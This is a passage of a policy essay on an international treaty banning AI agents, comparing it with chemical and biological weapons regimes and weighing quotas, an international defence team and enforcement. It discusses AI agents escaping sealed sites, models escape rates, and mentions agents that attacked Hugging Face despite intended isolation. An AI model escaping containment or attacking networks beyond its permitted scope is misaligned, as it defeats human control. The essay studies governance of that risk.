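The state must give the location and a technical description of its protective facilities, report each year on their past and planned production, and accept inspectors and monitoring instruments. It must announce a new facility at least 180 days before work begins. It may transfer the chemicals only to another party, which may not pass them on.

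The same rules apply to Russia and Malta. If all 193 parties held the full tonne, the total would be 193 tonnes, less than 0.3% of the amount the OPCW verified as destroyed. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but it would be of little use to an army that needed to contaminate a front line for weeks.

The treaty also offers states some compensation for giving up retaliation. Under Article X, a party that suffers or faces a chemical attack can ask for help, and every party must contribute. It can pay into a fund, agree with the OPCW to supply help when needed, or declare what help it might offer. The Trench notes that the OPCW can provide emergency assistance after an attack or a threat. The duty is fairly light, since a small payment satisfies it and no party has to fight for another. It still makes a national stock less necessary, because a state without masks or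 antidotes can ask for them.

The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work too, but it sets no quantity limits and requires no inspections. A dispute in 2001 showed how broadly a government can interpret such wording. That September, about six weeks after the United States rejected inspections under the biological protocol, The New York Times revealed several secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, and another planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

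American officials said the work was defensive because nobody can prepare for a weapon without knowing what it does. Critics replied that a separate paragraph of Article I bans equipment for delivering germs in hostile use, and that this paragraph has no exception for protective purposes. The dispute could not be settled because it depended on what the Americans intended, and no inspector could examine the projects. American officials probably would not have accepted the same explanation from Iran. An exception based only on purpose favours states whose intentions others are afraid to question.

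### An equal quota of sealed defensive agents

The best case for allowing some agents is their skill at finding unknown weaknesses in networks. An exception for this job would not need to let agents loose on live systems. A sealed agent, one confined to a closed test site, could attack a copy of a hospital's network while people repaired the real one. The clause might say:

1. Each party may run agents at one declared site, on chips with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.
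2. The agents may attack only copies of networks inside the site. The site has no outside connection, and people carry the results out.
3. The party declares its tests in advance, and inspectors can read unalterable records of what the agents did.
4. No party may run another party's quota or hold it on its territory.
5. The party reports every weakness its agents find to the treaty's technical body and the maker of the software within 30 days.

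The limit is set in chips because agents are hard to count. By the earlier estimates for hidden clusters, 16 chips could run between 26 and 800 agents, and nearly every government could afford that many chips. The reporting duty corresponds to Article X but is stricter, because a state with no test site would benefit from everyone else's discoveries.

States would be tempted to hide their best discoveries, since they could use weaknesses in a rival's software to attack it. Inspectors could check the reports against the site's records, but they would then learn about the weaknesses too. The software's makers would need time to fix the weaknesses before the technical body told every party.

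#### Why 16 chips are not like a tonne of sarin

The quota on Schedule 1 chemicals works because a permitted stock can't be copied. To make a thousand tonnes, a state needs ingredients and a much larger plant than the treaty allows it to keep for these chemicals. AI agents are software and easy to copy: a 700-gigabyte model can cross an internal connection of 10 gigabits per second in about nine minutes. The number of agents a cheating state can then run depends on how many chips it owns, which may include hundreds of thousands legally serving chat assistants. A quota on agents would therefore limit how many a state runs while it complies, but would hardly delay a breakout.

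Theft of an AI agent is also harder to notice, because a thief can copy the agent and leave the original in place, so the inventory is still correct, whereas a store that loses 10 kilograms of nerve agent is 10 kilograms short. Hatz reports a similar argument by Sastry and colleagues that the release of a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel.

The other big difference from chemical weapons is that testing a network's defences requires building an attack agent. A chemist testing a mask needs only a few grams of a known poison, and a mask that stops sarin today will stop it in ten years, because sarin does not change. Agents improve, so a network that resists last year's may fall to this year's. Defenders would want a test agent at least as good as any they expected to face, and would have to keep improving it. The exception would therefore give every participating state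 a permanent programme for developing better attack agents and a legal reason to train staff for it. The American germ projects raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Sealing the site would not remove all the risk, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Removing the outside connection would be a much stronger barrier than OpenAI's, but people would still have to bring in software and take out results. A quota for defensive testing would also preserve the activity that led to the July attack.

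#### Equal numbers and unequal power

A tonne of sarin is much the same whichever state holds it, but 16 chips are worth far more to a state with good models and engineers. Suppose two states each use their 16 chips to test copies of 50 networks a week. The stronger state's agents break into 30 of the copies, and its engineers repair all 30 networks. The weaker state's agents break into 10, and its engineers can repair only 4. The stronger state has then protected more than seven times as many networks with the same quota.

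Leaving the treaty would widen the gap further. If the stronger state owned a million chips and the weaker one a thousand, then at the cautious estimate of 1.65 agents per chip, they could run 1,650,000 and 1,650 agents once they abandoned the ban, even though their quotas had been equal. The same inequality exists under a strict ban, since it comes from the chips, but the quota adds a tested attack agent that is ready to copy.

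The rule against running another party's quota is meant to stop allies from pooling their chips. Without it, an alliance of 30 countries could put all 480 of its chips at one site in a single member's territory. Drafters could reduce other advantages by giving every site the same model and sending repair teams to states that lack engineers. They could do little about a breakout without limiting chips generally, which would affect much more than agents.

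An equal quota would therefore keep the ban universal in law, but great powers would benefit from it more than others. It would also add many new places from which agents could escape, which is a more serious problem than it appears.

The invented figures from the previous section can show this. Suppose the same five secret operators remain, and every holder of permitted agents is as careful as the enforcers were there, with a 1% chance of an escape each year. If 100 states take up the quota, the results are:

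| Rule | Permitted holders | Expected escapes a year | Share stopped | Serious events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ban | 0 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Two-tier regime | 5 | 0.55 | 90% | 0.055 |
| Equal quota | 100 | 1.50 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One international team | 1 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.051 |

Giving every state the same quota triples the number of escapes because it multiplies the number of holders. If the sealed agents raised the share stopped only to 80%, the quota would be no safer than having no agents. A figure of 90% is optimistic for agents that never touch a live network, so on these numbers the quota doesn't seem worth the extra escapes. There could be fewer escapes than this, because smaller sites might each have a risk below 1% and many states would never open one.

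### The plan to put atomic energy under one owner

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that no country should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. An international authority would own the uranium, run the hazardous plants and leave safer work to national governments. The group did not trust inspection alone, because a plant for peaceful energy could help make a bomb. Any state that ran a hazardous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

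The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that, if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the new system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first. The Soviets had reason to worry, because they would have had to open their country and stop their own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and knew how to make more.

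Hatz's review gives two accounts of why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The two accounts are compatible, since a country that suspects a trick will also care more about its sovereignty. But even with American concessions, a fairer plan might have failed because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own.

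Most recent proposals for a joint AI body are less ambitious. Many of those in Hatz's review follow the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the new body would set standards and monitor work that states and companies still did themselves. Others follow CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries do research together without giving up their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules on its use and share its benefits. None of these models would by itself make states give up agents. Emery-Xu and colleagues' revival of the Acheson-Lilienthal idea comes closest to what a universal ban would need.

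### An international defence team

A custodian for agents could have a narrower job than the atomic authority, because it would only have to run the defensive agents that states had given up, not own an industry. On most days it would attack copies of networks that parties sent it and tell them what to repair. If a rogue agent got into a party's systems, that party's government could invite the custodian's team to find it. The government could choose which networks the team entered and end the visit at any time.

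The hardware for a defensive team would be cheap. Five secret operators with 16 chips each would have 80 chips in total. A team with 1,000 chips, which would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, could run about 12 times as many agents as the five operators combined. The team would need this margin because it would have to protect thousands of hospitals from attackers who can pick a single weak one.

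The team's composition would be harder to agree on. American and Chinese companies have the best models and employ many of the people who understand them. If the team ran an American model on American chips in Virginia, Chinese officials would see the arrangement as a way to preserve American dominance, as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan in 1946. The treaty could require sites on several continents, limit each nationality to perhaps 15% of the staff, and have engineers from rival states examine the model together. It could also require three officials of different nationalities to approve the start of any operation on a live network. The parties would elect the team's council, which would have no vetoes or permanent seats.

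The atomic planners' idea of spreading the plants works less well for software. A state that seized one of four nuclear sites would get roughly a quarter of the plants, but one of four AI sites would give it the whole model, which it could copy onto its own chips within hours. Spies could steal the model without seizing a site. Hatz cites Ord's finding that Soviet spying defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. The team should therefore use models that would not transform the balance of power if stolen, even if this made it a somewhat weaker defender.

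Governments might also refuse to let the team in. A ministry under attack may prefer losing a server to showing its network to foreigners, and a team that waits for permission while an agent is spreading will arrive late. Parties could agree on access rules in advance and give the team copies of less secret networks, such as those of hospitals and power companies. Militaries would probably have to manage without the team.

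Even so, the team would add only one more holder, so on the invented figures above, it would need to raise the share of escapes stopped only from 40% to just over 41% to make the world safer than a strict ban would. The ban would also remain universal, provided that no state could command the team or block it from helping someone else. A drafter should try this before the other permanent exceptions, with an equal quota as a fallback if the great powers refuse to depend on an international body.

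The team would need to be working before the national phase-out ended, which raises Baruch's problem of sequence again. A power that wanted to keep its agents could delay the team's budget or argue over its staff, then say it was unsafe to disarm. The treaty should let the team start with a small site in the first year and keep the two-year deadline whether or not the team is ready. Some governments will find this reckless, but if the deadline depended on the team's readiness, any state able to delay the team could prolong its own exception.

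## Acting against a state that breaks the ban

Nobody has needed chemical weapons to enforce the chemical weapons ban. When President Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas in 1991, the United States kept its trade sanctions, its air force and its nuclear missiles. In April 2017, it fired cruise missiles at Syria three days after a Syrian sarin attack. A universal ban on AI agents would leave enforcers the same tools, but it is unclear whether they would work in time against a state running forbidden agents.

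### From a question to the Security Council

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for suspected violations, which Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out in detail:

1. A party that suspects another asks it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which passes on the question within 24 hours. The suspect gets another 10 days.
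3. The Council may ask a group of experts to study the available information. The group can't visit sites, but the accuser may demand a challenge inspection at any point.
4. If doubts remain 60 days after the matter reached the Council, the accuser may seek a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the parties.
5. The Council can ask a violator to put things right by a certain date. If the violator fails to do so, the Conference may suspend its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII*.
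6. If a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. It refers the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Conference can't expel a member or force anyone to impose sanctions. Negotiators tried to agree on a list of sanctions, but some states wanted to keep the response flexible. The treaty doesn't directly state who decides whether a party has broken it. Dorn and Scott link this gap to the United States, which insisted until the last days of the talks that nobody should make such decisions. A ban on agents should name the body that decides and its voting rule.

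Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force. The United States and China, the two states best able to break a ban on agents on a large scale, could each veto any such action against itself.

### The record since 1975

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from its start in 1975, but it kept expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had advised the American government in 1969, found this plausible for years, until his own investigation in the 1990s traced the deaths to the plant.

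The best evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Western experts then visited some civilian sites but never got into the main military laboratories. No government had taken a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States did not rebuild its own germ arsenal in response.

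Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the Arms Control Association. The OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stock by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts.

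In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify the culprits in chemical attacks in Syria. After it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed its renewal, and it closed in November 2017. OPCW members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting, 82 to 24, to let the organisation itself identify culprits in Syria. In April 2020 its new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and when Syria failed to do so, the Conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021. No member had received this penalty before, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

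Votes and missile strikes did not disarm Assad. The chemical attack on Douma came a year after the American strike of April 2017, and inspectors gained free access only after his opponents overthrew him in December 2024. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden bombs and rockets. Syria regained its rights in July and destroyed 42 munitions in August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The work may slow. The OPCW's head warned in October that the organisation was running out of money because members, above all the United States, were paying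 their dues late.

Governments acted much faster over the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. Britain blamed Russia within eight days, and by the end of the month more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. The OPCW identified the poison, a Novichok nerve agent, but did not say who used it. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died from the same Novichok that July. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a related agent. When 45 parties to the chemical treaty formally asked Russia to explain within 10 days, Russia replied with its own questions.

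Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a frog toxin. Russia denies poisoning him, and its OPCW envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that someone in the West had added the toxin to the samples (TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*). Tarabrin also argued that toxins belong under the biological weapons treaty and that the OPCW can't discuss them, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. His legal argument is weak, because the chemical weapons treaty covers toxic chemicals of any origin, but accepting it would move the dispute to a treaty with no inspectors. In July 2026 the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six Russians over work on chemical weapons,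 including epibatidine (Radio Svoboda's *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян через причетність до отруєння*).

Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using tear gas to drive its soldiers out of trenches and shelters. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. OPCW experts confirmed CS twice more in 2025 but did not say who had used it, because their mandate did not cover where the grenades came from (Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Russia objected that the experts had no mandate to investigate at all (TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*).

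On 17 November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW blamed Russian forces for dropping a CS grenade from a drone in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigation was the first to connect the gas found in Ukraine to the Russian military. Ukraine traced this type of grenade to a Russian state factory and says it has documented over 14,000 similar cases (UNN, *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report as based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW has confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, but this does not confirm who dropped the grenade.

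Eight days after the report came out, 34 countries and the EU called on the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*). The same week, Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*), though it has kept its vote in the Conference.

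| Violation or alleged violation | Time until someone officially named a culprit | Main response | Did it stop the conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ programme, from 1975 | 17 years, to Yeltsin's admission | Private pressure, limited visits | Partly, as the Soviet state collapsed |
| Syrian attacks of March 2017 | 3 years, by the OPCW | Loss of voting rights after 4 years | No |
| Salisbury, March 2018 | 8 days, by Britain | Expulsions within a month, then sanctions | Apparently not |
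| Navalny's death, February 2024 | 2 years, by five governments | EU sanctions after 29 months | Unknown |
| Tear gas in Ukraine, September 2024 | 26 months, by Ukraine | Lost elections, calls for OPCW action | No sign of it yet |

Both bans survived the slow and rather weak responses to violations, partly because no violator gained much. Assad's gas helped him in a civil war but did not make Syria a great power, and the Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with its secret germ weapons without revealing them. A state that broke a ban on AI agents could gain more, and could do so in secret.

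### Sanctions, bombs and nuclear deterrence against agents

Sanctions would hurt a country that imports its chips, but they mostly limit future purchases. A violator could already own all the chips it needs.

Conventional forces could destroy a large data centre in a night, but they could do little about agents on small servers that nobody has located. An air strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would also be an attack on a nuclear power. Even against a weaker country, one strike may not be enough. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were attacking Iran again by March 2026.

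Nuclear deterrence would still discourage a government from using its agents to shut down another country's power grid, but it would not make the government switch them off. It also discourages only an attacker who expects the victim to know whom to blame, and an agent can make an attack harder to trace by going through computers in several countries. A nuclear threat wouldn't be believable as a response to spying or small acts of sabotage.

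These tools therefore look sufficient to stop a small or medium-sized state from running agents in places inspectors can find, but none would reliably force the United States or China to stop.

### Schelling's objection

The American economist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer. In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he pointed out that governments would still know how to build them. A dozen countries might keep plans to rebuild quickly and to bomb each other's facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that a rival had already started. All of them would have a reason to hurry, because the first to finish a few bombs could threaten the rest or destroy their factories.

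The argument does not apply to every kind of disarmament. Schelling wrote in the early 1960s that the stability of a disarmed world depends on how a race to rearm would go. The situation is dangerous if a country can win by starting a month early, but a country gains little by starting first if its rivals can catch up before its lead is useful. A disarmament treaty may therefore be safer when all parties keep some ability to rearm.

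Bans on chemical and biological weapons mostly avoided this problem, because a country that secretly rearmed with them would still have faced nuclear missiles. Nuclear weapons would protect a ban on agents in the same way, making it more stable than nuclear abolition, as long as agents can't disable an opponent's nuclear forces. If planners came to believe, even wrongly, that agents could find submarines or break into command systems, a lead in agents might look decisive, and Schelling's argument would apply in full.

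#### How fast a state could break out

A state could break the ban within hours by running agents on chips that had legally served chat assistants the day before, which is faster than any chemical plant could be converted to make weapons. But other states would still have their own chips and could do the same as soon as they found out. This would limit the first state's lead to the time its violation had stayed hidden plus a few days.

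Training a much stronger model would take longer. At the speed Scher and colleagues estimate, 100,000 H100s would need about four months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Rivals that started training only after discovering the run would finish months later, and by then the cheating state might be using its agents to improve its next model.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These figures are for companies already working at full speed. After five years of a ban, teams would have dispersed, and only the staff of a secret project would still be in practice. A year of secret research could leave everyone else at least a year behind, even if they had as many chips as the secret project.

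Limiting chips slows a country that tries to break out of the ban, but also slows its victims as they try to catch up. Equal ceilings would keep either side from getting far ahead after both abandon the treaty. The stronger power will object that equal ceilings take away its advantage, but unequal holdings would leave the weaker power with the most to fear if the ban suddenly collapsed.

### A race between the cheat and the response

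Suppose a violation begins on day zero. Let *D* be the number of days until others detect it, *R* the number of days they then need to stop it, and *B* the number of days until the cheat has an advantage that others can't undo. The ban holds if

*D* + *R* < *B*.

The companion text to the MIRI draft agreement, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, would require a suspected state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Suppose the council takes two more days to vote on an inspection, the inspectors get in a day later, and they need a week to confirm the breach and switch off the chips. *R* is then 5 + 2 + 1 + 7 = 15 days. The chemical weapons procedure can take 70 days to reach a special session, and a 90-day grace period like Syria's would bring *R* to 160. The other figures in the table are invented, except for the *B* of 120, which comes from the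 four-month training run.

| Violation | *D* | *R* | *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run at a monitored site, fast procedure | 2 | 15 | 120 | Holds, with 103 days to spare |
| The same run, chemical procedure | 2 | 160 | 120 | Fails by 42 days |
| Monitored data centre switched from chat to agents, fast procedure | 7 | 15 | 30 | Holds, with 8 days to spare |
| Agents at a hidden site, fast procedure | 180 | 15 | 30 | Fails by 165 days |

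Enforcement fails in the hidden-site case only if the site's agents can gain a decisive advantage within a month. A few dozen agents probably couldn't, and their *B* might be many years or infinite. With tens of thousands, the outcome depends on finding the site sooner, because even cutting the 15-day response time to zero would hardly help.

A government that expects the response to arrive late will want to act before the facts are clear. Faster procedures help, but they also leave less time to discover a mistake. If governments treated 20 suspicions a year as urgent and attacked an innocent site in 1% of those cases, there would be an unjustified attack about every five years.

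### The right to strike in the MIRI text

Under the same sister text, the council can order extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and can call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which may include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

But an individual state may act without waiting for the council if it has "credible evidence" that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so the state should normally try trade restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council first. If it attacks, it must publicly name its target and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat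 it as a provocation.

A state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time. It could still face strikes after it leaves. The drafters point out that North Korea left the NPT and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions.

These rules are better than none, but they leave the important first step, judging the evidence, to the state that wants to attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain considered their evidence of chemical and biological weapons in Iraq credible and invaded, but the weapons turned out not to exist. The strikes also lack a clear basis in existing law. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before one does. Dorn and Scott found a similar dispute over whether the chemical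 treaty's Conference could recommend military action without the Security Council.

A government whose data centres had been bombed would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate. In practice, nobody would bomb an American or Chinese site, so the threat of force would fall on weaker states even though the duties applied to every state. The clause would also be far too severe for a ban on ordinary agents. The drafters believe superintelligence could kill everyone, which might justify a war to prevent it, but a company running an illegal coding agent would not justify one.

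### Deterrence by sabotage

States might instead slow each other down without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This approach requires little cooperation, and no state has to give up its agents first. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel.

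Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that an arrangement based on threatened sabotage would be stable. Rivals need to see each other's projects clearly and be able to damage them. Security at a leading laboratory must therefore be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Sabotage works better against big training runs than against agents, which an owner can move to other chips after an attack. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threatened sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt, which they prefer.

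The low rating seems too generous if the halt rests on a clause like the one above, since the halt and threatened sabotage would then both end with one state attacking another's computers. Still, a treaty gives governments agreed limits, inspectors and a place to ask questions before they attack. Under threatened sabotage, a government knows only what its spies report, and a power failure at a data centre may look like the start of a war. However, a written right to strike could make an attack easier to justify at home. The treaty is better than the threat alone, and would be better still without a right to strike, which the chemical treaty left out.

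Some remedies would not require bombing. The sister text lists three: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could confiscate them. Licensed chips are probably the safest option, because they can be restarted if the accusation proves false. To keep the ban universal, every party's chips would need the same licensing mechanism. Great powers will worry that a rival could withhold renewal during an unrelated crisis, and chips made before the treaty wouldn't have the mechanism.

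Without such locks, the strongest threat against a great power is that other states will also resume running agents. The treaty could allow this for a fixed period after two thirds of the parties confirm a serious violation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 offers a precedent. Many states joined it while reserving the right to answer gas with gas, and they kept stocks of gas for that purpose. Parties to a ban on agents would likewise keep models, staff and plans ready, and a government watching its rival rehearse those plans might not be able to tell whether the rival had already begun to break the ban.
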